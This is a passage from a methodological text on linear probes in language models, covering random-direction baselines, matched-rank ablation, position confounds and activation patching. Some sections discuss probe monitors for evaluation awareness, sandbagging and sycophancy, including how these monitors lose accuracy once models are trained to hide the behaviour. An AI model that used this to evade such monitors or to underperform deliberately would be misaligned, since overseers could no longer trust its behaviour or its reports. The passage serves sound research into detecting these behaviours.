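The damage from removing a single random subspace may happen to be unusually large or small. If the researcher calculates a p-value as in a permutation test, with random subspaces in place of shuffled labels, the smallest possible value is 0.5 with one draw and 0.05 with 19. *Refit the Probe* used 500 random directions for its tests of single directions. Nadaf drew only one random subspace, so the uncertainty intervals for that control cover variation between prompts but not between subspaces.

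In a variant they call mnestic probing, Rozanova and colleagues kept only the learned directions and removed everything else. As a control, they kept only a few random directions. With as few as three, a model sometimes performed as well as with the full activation and sometimes far worse, depending on which directions were drawn. A researcher who drew only one random set that happened to perform well could wrongly conclude that the learned directions are no better than random ones.

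Removing a few random directions from a large activation gives much steadier results because nearly every draw has almost no effect, so more draws probably wouldn't have changed Nadaf's 27.5 percent much. They also wouldn't correct the mismatch in variance, since every random subspace would contain too little variance.

A search over positions requires more random draws. Suppose the researcher in the imaginary study removes directions in each of the 640 cells and reports the cell with the most damage. Each round of the control then has to draw a random subspace for every cell, matched to that cell's rank, and keep only the largest damage across all cells. With 99 rounds, this takes 63,360 tests of the model.

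### Adding a random direction

Researchers also test directions by steering, which means adding them to the activations. Matching the size of the change is easier here than with removal, because adding a vector of length 5 moves every activation by 5 whatever the vector's direction. Nadaf added a vector from the persona subspace to the original model's activations, without any fine-tuning, and the share of misaligned answers rose as the vector got longer, reaching 45.4 percent. Random vectors of the same lengths produced no misaligned answers.

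Random vectors aren't always neutral. Nadaf cites an experiment in which Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a persona direction during fine-tuning. This raised misalignment from 24 to 51 percent, while a random vector of the same length lowered it. The effect looks larger compared with the random vector than with the unsteered model, so readers need all three rates to judge it. Drake and Eberstadt had only one training run for each condition, so the drop with the random vector could be ordinary variation between runs.

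## Random directions as a baseline for what a probe reads

Researchers also compare probes with random directions without altering the model, by projecting the activations onto a random direction and measuring how well the projections predict the label. Papers use names such as "random baseline" and "random probe" for three different procedures, each of which tests a different explanation for a probe's score.

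### Three baselines with similar names

For an **unfitted random direction**, the researcher draws a vector u without using the labels, scores each text by u·h and computes the AUROC. The null hypothesis is that any direction would separate the classes as well as the probe's direction does.

For a **refitted classifier**, the researcher draws a random subspace of the same rank as the probe, as in the previous section, projects each activation onto it, and trains a new classifier on the resulting coordinates. The null hypothesis is that the probe's subspace holds no more readable information about the label than any other subspace of the same rank.

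To get a **shuffled-label direction**, the researcher shuffles the training labels and fits a probe to the full activations as usual. The null hypothesis is that the activations carry no information about the label and the score comes from the fitting procedure.

These baselines can give very different results on the same data. Suppose each activation vector has 4,096 entries, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the distance between the class means is 8. With plenty of training and test texts, the results would be as follows.

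| What reads the activation | AUROC on new texts |
|---|---|
| Best possible direction | 1.00 |
| Unfitted random direction | 0.46 to 0.54 in two thirds of draws |
| Classifier refitted in 100 random directions | about 0.81 |
| Classifier refitted in 1,000 random directions | above 0.99 |
| Difference of means fitted to shuffled labels | 0.36 to 0.64 in two thirds of draws |

The refitted classifiers do well because each random direction captures a little of the difference between the classes, and a classifier can combine them. The shuffled-label directions vary more than the unfitted ones because the difference between the classes adds to the variance of the activations. A direction fitted to shuffled labels therefore still partly aligns with that difference, with a random sign.

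### How many directions a probe reads

To match the rank of a random baseline to the probe's, the researcher has to know how many directions the probe reads. A probe for K classes usually has K weight vectors and picks the class with the highest score. Adding the same vector v to all of them raises every score by v·h, where h is the activation. This changes neither the chosen class nor the probabilities, so only the differences between the weight vectors matter. The K − 1 differences w₂ − w₁, w₃ − w₁, …, w_K − w₁ determine all the others, so the probe reads at most K − 1 directions.

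A probe that chooses among K classes reads at most K − 1 directions, so a two-class probe reads one, even if the software stores two weight vectors. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, apply this rule to probes for questions with three or four options. They subtract the average weight vector from each class's weight vector and keep only the directions that exceed rounding error, which leaves at most two directions for three options and three for four. The number can be lower than K − 1. If the classes are "small", "medium" and "large", for example, a probe may read them from a single direction. A set of K separate yes-or-no probes, each with its own threshold, can read K directions.

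For a two-class probe, a refitted classifier of equal rank uses only one random direction, so it can learn only which end of that direction is the positive class and where to put the threshold. A shuffled-label probe has the same number of classes as the real probe, so its rank has the same upper limit.

### Why the comparison needs held-out data

Comparing a probe with a random direction on the training data can't expose overfitting. In the imaginary study with 200 training texts, the probe can reach a training AUROC of 1.0 on coin-toss labels, while random directions stay around 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.04. The gap arises only because the probe has 4,096 weights to adjust and a random direction has none. A direction fitted to shuffled labels would also reach 1.0, which would reveal the overfitting.

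The memorising probe drops to about 0.5 on held-out texts, which is enough to show that it has found nothing. A random direction is useful when a probe scores well on held-out texts, because it tests whether other directions also separate the classes.

In *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures*, Hoang, Do and colleagues (2025) used shuffled labels on held-out data. They trained probes on 21 models to predict which of 11 places in a list held the requested entry, keeping all inputs made from the same list in one split. With the real labels, accuracy at the best layer was between 45 and 100 percent. With shuffled labels, it was between 9.3 and 9.9 percent, slightly above the chance level of 9.1.

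Choosing the best layer can explain this small excess. Each test set had about 4,400 inputs, so an average over five runs has a standard error of roughly 0.2 percentage points. The best of several dozen layers would have an accuracy of about 9.5 percent, which is about two standard errors above chance.

### Why the average is always 0.5

Reversing a direction reverses the order of the scores, so if u has an AUROC of A, −u has an AUROC of 1 − A. Since u and −u are equally likely to be drawn, the average AUROC over all random directions is exactly 0.5 for any dataset, even one in which the classes are perfectly separable. How far individual directions stray from 0.5 is more informative than this average, because it depends on the dataset.

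If both classes are roughly normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, and δ is the difference between their means, the AUROC along u is

AUROC = Φ(u·δ / √(2uᵀΣu)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For a random u of length 1 in d dimensions, u·δ varies around zero with a standard deviation of ‖δ‖/√d. The variance along u, uᵀΣu, is about trace(Σ)/d, provided no few directions dominate the total. The dimension cancels out, leaving

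AUROC ≈ Φ(z·r/√2), with r = ‖δ‖/√trace(Σ),

where z is a draw from a standard normal distribution. The spread thus depends on r, the distance between the class means relative to the total variance within the classes. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, uses the same ratio to measure how well each layer of a model separates two classes.

Suppose the distance between the means equals the square root of the total variance, so r = 1. An untrained direction with z = 1 then has an AUROC of Φ(0.71), or 0.76. About a third of random directions have AUROCs above 0.76 or below 0.24.

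| r | AUROC at z = 1 | Standard deviation of AUROC over random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.34 |

When r is 1, a random direction often does as well as a trained probe with an AUROC of 0.76. A small test set further widens the spread of AUROCs across random directions.

A trained probe also has an advantage over a random direction because its sign is fitted to the training labels. If the researcher also uses those labels to choose the sign of each random direction, the average for r = 1 rises from 0.50 to about 0.70.

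### A random-probe control for evaluation awareness

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied whether six models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use. At each layer, they took the difference of means over 16 pairs of prompts, which matched except that one indicated a real user and the other an evaluation. They then used this direction to distinguish 100 prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, from 100 in WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with ChatGPT. The AUROC at the last token was above 0.7 at each model's best layer.

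As a control, Heidari and colleagues drew ten random directions at each layer. The average AUROC of these directions was about 0.5 at every layer, and the standard deviation was small. They conclude that the separation is specific to their own direction and isn't a generic property of the activations.

The narrow bands are evidence that arbitrary directions don't explain the result of 0.7, although the average of 0.5 is not. With 100 texts per class, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.04. One appendix describes the test set as fixed across draws and another as resampled, but chance should contribute about the same amount either way. If the bands are close to that width, 0.7 is almost five standard deviations above the average. Choosing the best of 64 layers would bring a random direction to only about 0.60.

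The control doesn't show that the direction represents evaluation awareness. Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that MASK and WildChat also differ in topic, style and length. A direction that tracked any of these differences would also beat random ones. They argue that their direction is unlikely to do so because the prompts within each of the 16 pairs match in these respects.

However, the sign of the separation varies. At several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning the direction tended to rank the benchmark prompts as closer to ordinary use than the real conversations were. In Nemotron3-49B, averaging over all tokens gave an AUROC of about 0.3 from the middle layers onward. Heidari and colleagues infer that the sign depends on the benchmark. A harder control would fit directions to 16 pairs that differ in something unrelated to evaluation, such as formality,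 and test whether those directions also separate MASK from WildChat.

They use random directions more carefully when they compare the probe's score for a prompt with how openly the model mentions being tested. Correlations with random directions also average zero, so they report the largest of the ten draws. The probe's strongest correlation exceeded this in only two of six models, Qwen3-32B (0.188 vs. 0.134) and Olmo3-7B (0.159 vs. 0.124). A probe no better than a random direction would beat the largest of ten about one time in 11, so it would do so in two or more of six models about 10 percent of the time. This supports their conclusion that the probe's score does little to predict which prompts lead the model to mention a test.

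### Refitting a classifier on random neurons

*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) shows how well a classifier can do with badly chosen inputs. In this paper, a neuron is one of the 768 numbers in an activation. Earlier studies used a probe to rank neurons by how informative they were about a grammatical property, then gave the same probe only the top k neurons and treated its accuracy as a measure of how good the ranking was.

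Antverg and Belinkov separated the method of ranking neurons from the classifier trained on them. They ranked the neurons of multilingual BERT with three methods, and added the reverse of each ranking and a random one. They then trained two classifiers on the top k neurons of each ranking, one linear and one that modelled each class as a normal distribution. They repeated this for 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

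In almost half of the combinations, the proper rankings did better than the random one, which did better than the reversed ones, as expected. In the rest, the choice of classifier could matter more than the choice of neurons. With enough neurons, the normal-distribution classifier sometimes scored higher with a random or even a reversed ranking than the linear classifier did with its best ranking. In other combinations, the activations didn't fit a normal distribution, and the linear classifier beat the normal-distribution classifier while using a random or reversed ranking.

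Part of the normal-distribution classifier's success came from memorising words, since it had lower selectivity than the linear one once k was large enough. A refitted baseline is therefore fair only if it uses the same type of classifier and the same number of inputs as the probe. Even then, a high score on random neurons may mean that the information is spread across the whole activation, not that the probe has failed. In that case, the probe's score can't support a claim that the information sits in a few particular neurons or directions.

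### Comparing probes at different positions

After fitting probes at many positions, a researcher may want to know whether two of them read the same direction. If the probes at positions 7 and 12 have a cosine similarity of only 0.1, they are still much more similar than two random directions in 4,096 dimensions usually are.

The cosine between a random direction and a fixed vector in d dimensions averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√d, because the vector's component along a random direction accounts for 1/d of its squared length on average. In 4,096 dimensions the typical size is 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than six times what is typical for a random direction.

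The cosine also has an upper limit below 1, because a direction estimated from a limited number of texts is noisy. Like Jalal-Kamali, Henry computed a difference of means from each half of the examples and compared the two. The cosine between them averaged 0.970 over seven models but was only 0.760 in Gemma-2-2B, so the limit needs to be measured for each model.

Henry then compared directions across layers for 17 concepts in 29 models. The average cosine between the first and last layer of a region where a concept's separation peaks was 0.285. This is well below the limit of 0.970, although Henry notes that the limit comes from the layer with the clearest signal and would probably be lower at the start of a region. It is also far above 1/√d, the typical size of the cosine between random directions, so the directions change a great deal but remain related. Henry calls cosines below 0.1 nearly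 orthogonal, but in a wide model such a value can still be several times 1/√d.

Probes with more than two classes read several directions, so the researcher compares subspaces using principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already used.

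Park and colleagues used the average principal angle to compare the subspaces of two probes at the same layer, one for the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and one for the answer the model would give. For random subspaces of matched rank, the average was about 88.7°, slightly below 90° because the method finds the best-aligned directions and no principal angle can exceed 90°. For the two probes, it was between 60° and 80° in the early to middle layers and close to 90° in the late ones.

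They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the readings rather than the directions. They projected the activations onto each subspace and measured how similarly the two projections arranged the examples, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was between 0.4 and 0.8 at the layers of interest, compared with at most about 0.2 when one of the subspaces was random.

Perpendicular directions can give similar readings if the activations are correlated. In the two-number example from the first section, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, yet within each class their readings have a correlation of 0.8. An angle near 90° therefore doesn't show that two probes rely on unrelated information.

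### Why uneven variance makes these baselines too lenient

If activations varied equally in all directions, the CKA between a probe's subspace and a random rank-three subspace would be below 0.01. Park and colleagues' baseline is much higher, up to 0.2, because a few directions hold much of the variance in real activations and almost any two subspaces capture some of it.

The 1/√d baseline does not account for this unevenness. A difference of means tends to align with directions in which the activations vary a lot, even when the labels are random. If nearly all the variance were spread evenly over 50 of the 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated differences of means would have a typical cosine of 1/√50, or 0.14. The cosine of 0.1 between positions 7 and 12 would then be consistent with chance, even though it is about six times the 1/√d baseline.

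To get a fairer baseline, the researcher can shuffle the labels, fit a direction at each position with the same shuffled labels, compute the cosine between the two directions, and repeat this many times. Both positions need the same shuffle because their activations come from the same texts, which alone can make the two directions similar.

Uneven variance also makes unfitted directions easier to beat on AUROC. Suppose r is 0.2, and 90 percent of the variance within the classes lies in directions unrelated to the label. Every random direction picks up that noise, so a direction with z = 1 has an AUROC of 0.56. Among random directions that avoid the noise, the same z gives 0.67. A trained probe can learn to avoid the noise, which may account for part of its lead over the unfitted directions. Random directions drawn only from the less noisy part of the activation space, or probes trained for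 other properties of the same texts, would be a harder baseline to beat.

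## What a token position gives away by itself

In the imaginary study, the probe at layer 18 and position 12 might score well because most positive texts have the word "not" at position 12. Neither held-out data nor shuffled labels would expose this, because the word predicts the label in both the training and test texts. Several other features of a position can inflate a probe's score in the same way, and some of them affect only pooled probes.

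### Clues that recur in the test texts

| What may predict the label | Probe at one position | Pooled probe |
|---|---|---|
| The token at the position | Affected | Affected |
| The text before the position | Affected | Affected |
| The slot in a template | Affected only if the classes use different templates | Affected |
| The index of the position | Not affected if the count runs from the start | Affected |
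| The unusual activation of the first token | Not affected | Affected |
| Which texts are long enough to reach the position | The score describes only those texts | Affected through the index |

A probe fitted only at position 12, counted from the start, can't use the index to predict the label, because the index is 12 in every text. When a researcher pools tokens from many positions, the index varies, and a probe can usually recover it from the activations. Suppose all positive texts have 40 tokens, all negative texts have 20, and the researcher treats each token as an example. A probe that scores tokens only by position, with later tokens scoring higher, has an AUROC of 0.75. Half of the positive tokens come after position 20 and score higher than every negative token, and the other half score higher than a random negative token about half the time.

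The index can again reveal the class when researchers count from the end of the text. For example, when the last token is at index 40 in one class and 20 in the other, a last-token probe could separate the classes perfectly by length. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) requires researchers to check for this by sorting the texts into ten bands by length, discarding texts until both classes have the same length distribution, and repeating the test.

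In many language models, the activation at the first token is far larger than at any other. If it is 100 times the size of a typical activation, it adds 5 times that typical size to the average over a 20-token text, but only 2.5 times to the average over a 40-token text. A mean-pooled probe can therefore predict the text's length from the average, unless the researcher leaves out the first token. A per-position probe avoids this problem because the first token is often the same start marker in every text.

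Late positions exist only in long texts. If the AUROC is 0.70 at position 10 and 0.80 at position 30, the information may have become clearer, or the long texts may be easier to classify. Rescoring position 10 on only the texts that reach position 30 would distinguish these explanations.

A per-position probe can pick up on differences in template if the two classes use different templates. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* examines probes that seem to detect whether a model is being tested. Benchmark questions usually have a structured format and ordinary requests don't, so the paper varies format and genre separately. The probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format and failed to generalise across free-form prompts.

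Random assignment prevents the token itself from being a clue to the label. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used probes to predict when a model had learned about a person, and they gave each person a random name. They also ran their probes on the model before it had learned any of the names, and accuracy was 50 percent. Any clue in the wording of the questions would have been available to those probes too.

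### Scores before the texts diverge

Left-to-right models have a built-in check for leaks. Where all texts begin with the same tokens, no probe can tell the classes apart at those positions. If the beginnings vary but are unrelated to the label, held-out scores should differ from 0.5 only by chance. In the imaginary study, seven such positions would supply 7 × 32 = 224 cells where the correct result is known to be chance performance.

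A score clearly above chance in these cells means that information has leaked. The position numbers may be off by one, so the probe reads a later token than intended. The model may also attend to later tokens, as BERT does, or the test data may contain near-copies of training texts. A score clearly below chance suggests that, as in Yen's random split, paired texts with opposite labels were divided between the training and test sets.

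The map from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, which is dark before the invented name, passes this check. In their 15-token test question, the layer 13 activations for different names had an average cosine similarity of 1.0000 at each of the first six tokens and about 0.30 at the seventh.

The check works only if nothing before the divergence can be related to the label. Orgad and colleagues found a strong signal right after the question, before the answer began. That signal is not a leak, because some questions are harder than others, and difficulty affects whether the answer is correct.

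Chance AUROC can also be below 0.5 when researchers combine scores from several folds. Suppose ten texts begin identically, five are positive, and the researcher leaves out one text at a time. In the identical opening, the probe can learn only the share of positives among the other nine texts. This share is 4/9 when the left-out text is positive and 5/9 when it is negative, so every positive text gets a lower score than every negative one. The AUROC is therefore 0, although the activations contain no information about the class. Giving both classes equal weight in training removes this effect.

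### Two controls for a pooled probe

The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* pool activations from every token of a model's written reasoning, so token position could produce spurious results. Mehrafarin and Konstas gave 9,120 questions from 25 tasks to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, telling them once to reason step by step and once to give only the answer. In the answer-only run, they replaced the activation at the last token of the prompt with the activation from each token of the reasoning in turn. If the model then answered correctly, they labelled the copied activation positive. On average over the tasks, 17 percent of Llama's activations and 28 percent of Qwen's were positive.

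For each task and layer, they fitted one probe to predict this label. They grouped the five folds by question, balanced the classes for training, tested on all activations in each held-out fold, and chose the L2 penalty by nested cross-validation. The mean AUROC was 0.836 for Llama at layer 29 and 0.796 for Qwen at layer 25.

Separate probes for each position would have kept the index constant, but most tasks have only 250 questions, so each probe would have had at most 250 activations. Pooling gave about 1.8 million activations per layer for Llama and 2.2 million for Qwen, across all tasks.

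The grouped folds don't rule out a probe that relies only on token position. Activations from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often than later ones, and this also holds for new questions. A probe could therefore estimate how far along a token is and predict the usual success rate at that point. To measure this, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two control probes with the same folds and penalties as the real probes.

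The **origin control** assigns one random label to each token position and uses it for every activation at that position, keeping positives as common as in the real data. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying the position an activation came from, so a high score would show that it can distinguish positions well enough to memorise a label for each.

The **within-position control** shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, separately in each fold. Each position keeps its success rate, but the questions that succeed there are now random. A high score would mean that the success rates alone are enough to predict the label.

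The table gives the AUROCs, with the controls for single tasks calculated from the reported differences.

| Model and task | Real labels | Origin control | Within-position control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mean of 25 tasks | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen, mean of 25 tasks | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |
| Llama, Multistep Arithmetic | 0.879 | 0.747 | 0.699 |
| Qwen, Tracking Shuffled Objects (three objects) | 0.802 | 0.711 | 0.532 |
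| Qwen, Causal Judgement | 0.524 | 0.545 | 0.482 |

On average, position accounts for little of the score. Multistep Arithmetic is an exception, since the positions' success rates alone give an AUROC of 0.70 for Llama. The task with shuffled objects shows why both controls are useful. Its positions are easy to recognise, perhaps because Qwen's reasoning has nearly the same layout for every question, but they hardly help predict the real label.

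The probe failed only on Causal Judgement with Qwen, where its AUROC was 0.524, with a standard deviation of 0.053 across folds. Selectivity against the within-position control was still positive, at 0.042, because the control happened to score below 0.5. Mehrafarin and Konstas report positive selectivity for all 50 probes, including this one, so selectivity needs to be read alongside the raw score. They suggest that Qwen may encode the two classes in a way that a linear probe can't easily separate. Llama's probe had an AUROC of 0.800 on the same task.

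The probes also worked on tasks they had not been trained on, with a mean AUROC of 0.663 for Llama and 0.630 for Qwen. The within-position controls scored only 0.518 and 0.507 in this test, so a shared pattern of success rates across tasks doesn't explain the transfer.

Neither control rules out the possibility that the probe is recognising easy questions. If almost any activation from an easy question leads to the right answer and almost none from a hard one does, a probe can score well without distinguishing between activations from the same reasoning. Shuffling labels across questions removes this clue from the control, so the control would score near 0.5 even if the probe relied on it. Computing the AUROC within each question would test for this. The token is another possible clue, since activations at a number may lead to the right answer more often than activations at a comma. The researcher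 could test for that by shuffling labels only among activations at the same token.

### A classifier that sees only position

A more direct way to measure the influence of position is to give a classifier only the position. In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) studied Qwen3-32B as a customer service agent for a simulated shop. The agent calls functions, for example to look up a customer and then an order. For each pair of calls in a conversation, a probe predicted whether the later call took an argument from the earlier call's output.

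A pair counted as positive if a string of at least four characters from the first call's output reappeared in the second call's arguments. This gave 286 positive pairs out of 1,129, from 105 conversations. The probe read the activations right after each of the two calls, averaged over seven layers, and was tested by leaving out one conversation at a time.

| Input to the classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
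| Trained network, shuffled labels, highest of 500 runs | 0.565 |
| Untrained network and position | 0.738 |
| Untrained network | 0.755 |
| Position alone | 0.792 |
| Position and tool names | 0.823 |
| Position, tool names and text overlap | 0.830 |
| Trained network | 0.869 |

"Position" means five numbers: the place of each of the two calls, the distance between them, the total number of calls, and the later call's place as a fraction of that total. These numbers are very informative because the conversations follow a routine in which the agent finds the user, then the order, then changes or cancels it.

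The trained network beats the best run on shuffled labels by 0.30. It beats a classifier given only position by 0.0775 (95 percent interval 0.032 to 0.127), and by 0.039 (0.012 to 0.063) when that classifier is also given tool names and text overlap. The activations therefore contain information beyond these features, but much less than one would conclude from the shuffled labels alone. The position baseline is also strict, because it uses the total number of calls, which depends on later parts of the conversation that the activations can't contain.

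The untrained network's 0.755 probably comes largely from position too. A probe on its initial token vectors scored only 0.533, and Sun and Kazakov attribute the rest to how the model's layers encode position. Adding the five position numbers to the untrained network's activations lowered the score to 0.738, below the score from those numbers alone. With 10,240 activation values and only 1,129 pairs, noise in the activations can easily obscure five useful inputs. With the position numbers added, the trained network scored 0.869, which is 0.131 higher than the untrained network with the same addition.

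Their result for the trained network's initial token vectors is harder to interpret. The AUROC was 0.205, which they flip to 0.795 and take as evidence that these vectors already carry information about the pairs. But a score far below 0.5 doesn't establish a signal under this design. Leaving out one conversation at a time can push a score below chance by itself, because whatever is unusual about the missing conversation is underrepresented in the training data.

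The activations' lead over position alone depends on the labels and the dataset. When Sun and Kazakov counted only pairs in which one call passed a proper identifier to another, the score from position alone fell to 0.658 and the lead grew to 0.289. They also predicted indirect dependencies, which run through an intermediate call, in a benchmark where the model writes its whole plan at once. Position alone scored 0.891 on that task, and the activations scored about 0.02 lower.

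### Text that gives the label away

A revealing word at position 3 can also help a probe at position 12. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) measures how much revealing text contributes to monitors for sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), sycophancy and bias. This text may be a system prompt related to the behaviour, or reasoning in which the model mentions it. Filtering it out lowered the monitors' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

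The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without mentioning it. Probes on these models had an AUROC of 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. This training also changes the models' activations, which could account for part of the drop. If filtering only excludes the revealing tokens from the probe's average, later activations can still carry their content. Deleting those tokens from the model's input is a stricter test.

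Removing words can also create a new difference between the classes. In *The Illusion of Intent*, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when highly predictive words were removed. If those words had been the only difference between the classes, the AUROC would have fallen to about 0.5, so the activations still separate the classes, but in the opposite direction. The drop shows that the probes depended on those words, but it doesn't rule out other differences in the activations.

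Researchers can measure what the text gives away by training a classifier on the text alone. Braun does this for probes meant to detect whether a model saw a benchmark during training. The classifier's inputs are:

- the average of the model's initial token vectors, before any layer has processed them
- sequences of three to five characters
- simple measures such as text length, word length and the share of digits
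- the probabilities that a different language model assigns to the text

On WikiMIA, a dataset that separates Wikipedia texts by date, this classifier had a balanced accuracy of about 0.86. On two parts of the Pile, a large training corpus, it scored between 0.49 and 0.52 at telling training texts from validation texts. The WikiMIA texts differ in topic and vocabulary whether or not the model has seen them, so Braun draws no conclusion from a probe's success on that dataset.

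Subtracting the text classifier's score from the probe's score can be a very unreliable correction. Braun tested this difference in simulations with no real effect and a nominal error rate of 5 percent. The test gave false positives 3 percent of the time when the text classifier had 96 inputs and 99 percent of the time when it had 1,200. The extra inputs added mostly noise, which lowered the text classifier's accuracy from 0.652 to 0.570 and made the probe look better by comparison. The position baseline in the tool-call study has the opposite imbalance, with five inputs to the probe's 10,240, so it is more likely to understate the probe's lead.

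Surface differences between texts can also make probe accuracy vary across layers. Braun split texts that the model had supposedly never seen into two groups by their surface features and fitted probes to tell the groups apart. For the WikiMIA texts, accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then fell, varying by 12.6 points across layers in one model and 29.1 in another. A peak in the middle layers therefore doesn't prove that a probe has detected more than vocabulary.

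Braun also restricts probes to activations before the first token that depends on the property under study. For example, if each text is a question followed by its correct answer, an activation after the answer reflects how well the model predicted that answer. A probe there can separate familiar questions from unfamiliar ones by how well the model can answer them, which is the effect that familiarity was supposed to explain.

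### Balancing the classes at each position

Another approach is to remove a suspected clue from the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted to know whether their probes recognised recently learned names by simple properties of the activations or by the model's confidence. In a model that had learned the names in two batches, they computed six statistics of each activation, including its length, largest value and variance. They divided each statistic into bins and discarded examples until each combination of bins held equal numbers from both batches. They did the same separately for seven statistics of the model's output, such as its entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

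Discarding examples to balance the data can by itself lower a probe's accuracy, so a second probe was trained on a random subset the same size as the balanced one, and a third on all the data. All three were tested on the same held-out names. Only a drop below the accuracy of the probe trained on the random subset can count as an effect of balancing.

Over the last ten tokens of the question, balancing the activation statistics lowered accuracy more than random removal did at only two or three positions. Balancing the output statistics affected two positions, by a larger amount. Balancing the statistics of 20 continuations generated from each position lowered accuracy by up to several percentage points at most positions, but the signal remained strong.

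Activation length can't fully explain the probes' accuracy. At token 12, counting from zero, the activations from both batches had an average length of 11.31, yet probes were right about 70 percent of the time. At the last token, the averages were 15.43 and 16.14, so length could have helped there. Balancing controls only for the statistics the researchers measured, so a probe may still rely on some other difference.

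## A worked case, finding where a model holds a word it will write later

A language model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet could choose the rhyme word when it reaches the end of the line, or choose it earlier and write the line to end with it. The line break is a natural place to look for an early choice, because the model has read the whole first line but has not started the second. Ma and Rui probed for the future rhyme word at and around the line break in models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

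### Probing at the line break

They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write 1,200 couplets. They then removed the second lines and let each model under study write its own. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright," for example, a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night." The label is the rhyme word the model itself wrote, in this case "night". On average, the rhyme word comes eight tokens after the line break.

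For each layer and position, Ma and Rui fitted a probe on 1,000 of the couplets and tested it on the other 200. The probe scores every token in the vocabulary, and one of their measures counts the probe as correct if the rhyme word is among its five highest-scoring tokens. In Gemma-3-27B, an activation has 5,376 numbers and the vocabulary has 262,208 tokens, so each probe has about 1.4 billion weights. With that many weights, only the probe's score on the other 200 couplets is informative.

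Probes did well at the last word of the first line and at the line break, but much worse at positions in the second line. If activations contained more information about the rhyme as the text went on, probes in the second line should have done better.

As a negative control, Ma and Rui fitted probes to ordinary text from the Pile. Probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than a baseline based only on how common each token is. Activations therefore don't generally reveal what the model will write eight tokens later.

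This control can't distinguish a planned rhyme from information kept from the first line. In a couplet, the last word of the first line narrows down the rhyme, and ordinary text has no such word. A probe that detects "fright" at the line break can learn from the training couplets that "night" often follows, even if the model hasn't chosen a rhyme yet. The activation at the line break can contain information from anywhere in the first line, even though the line-break token is the same in every couplet.

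One could measure this by training a classifier on the first line's last word alone, as Sun and Kazakov did with position. One could also collect many first lines that end in "fright" and test whether the probe distinguishes those the model will rhyme with "night" from those it will rhyme with "sight". Ma and Rui report neither test.

### The largest gap over layers

Ma and Rui summarise each model with one number, the accuracy at the line break minus the accuracy at the next position, taken at the layer where this gap is largest. In the Gemma-3 family, the gap rises from 0.11 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Their 95 percent interval for the gap at the chosen layer is above zero for every Gemma-3 model and for the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, but it includes zero for the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

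The interval doesn't account for the choice of layer, though it is also wider than necessary, which partly offsets this. With 200 test couplets, the gap between two probes has a standard error of up to 0.05 if their errors are independent. The largest gap over 10 independent layers would then average 0.08 by chance, and the largest over 30 would average 0.10. The gap of 0.11 in the smallest Gemma-3 model could therefore be mostly luck. The gap of 0.38 is too large to be mostly luck, since it is more than seven standard errors above zero.

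The gap would probably still grow with model size after a correction for choosing the best layer. That choice inflates a small gap more than a large one, because a layer with a large real advantage tends to rank first regardless of noise. A correction would therefore lower the 0.11 more than the 0.38.

A permutation test based on the largest gap could make this correction, but it needs a record of which couplets each probe got right, and Ma and Rui didn't keep one.

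### Activation patching

To find out whether a model uses the information at the line break, Ma and Rui replaced activations from one text with activations from another. This is called activation patching:

1. Run the model on a first line that ends in "fear" and save the activation at one layer and position.
2. Run the model on the same line ending in "fright", and replace the activation in the same cell with the saved one.
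3. Let the model write the second line, and check whether it rhymes with "fear".

The two prompts differ only in their last word, so the patch can't introduce a new topic. There is also no rank to match, as there is when removing a probe's directions, because the model produced the inserted activation itself. To check that the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model, Ma and Rui also replaced the activation at the last word of the first line with zeros or with one from a sentence about the weather. These replacements produced the other rhyme rarely, if at all.

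They used five pairs of prompts and had each model write a second line 20 times per pair. The table shows the percentage of lines that used the other prompt's rhyme when they patched all layers at one position.

| Model | Patch at the last word (%) | Patch at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 7 |

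In the first four models, probes predicted the rhyme word better at the line break than at the next position. Patching the line break changed the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B.

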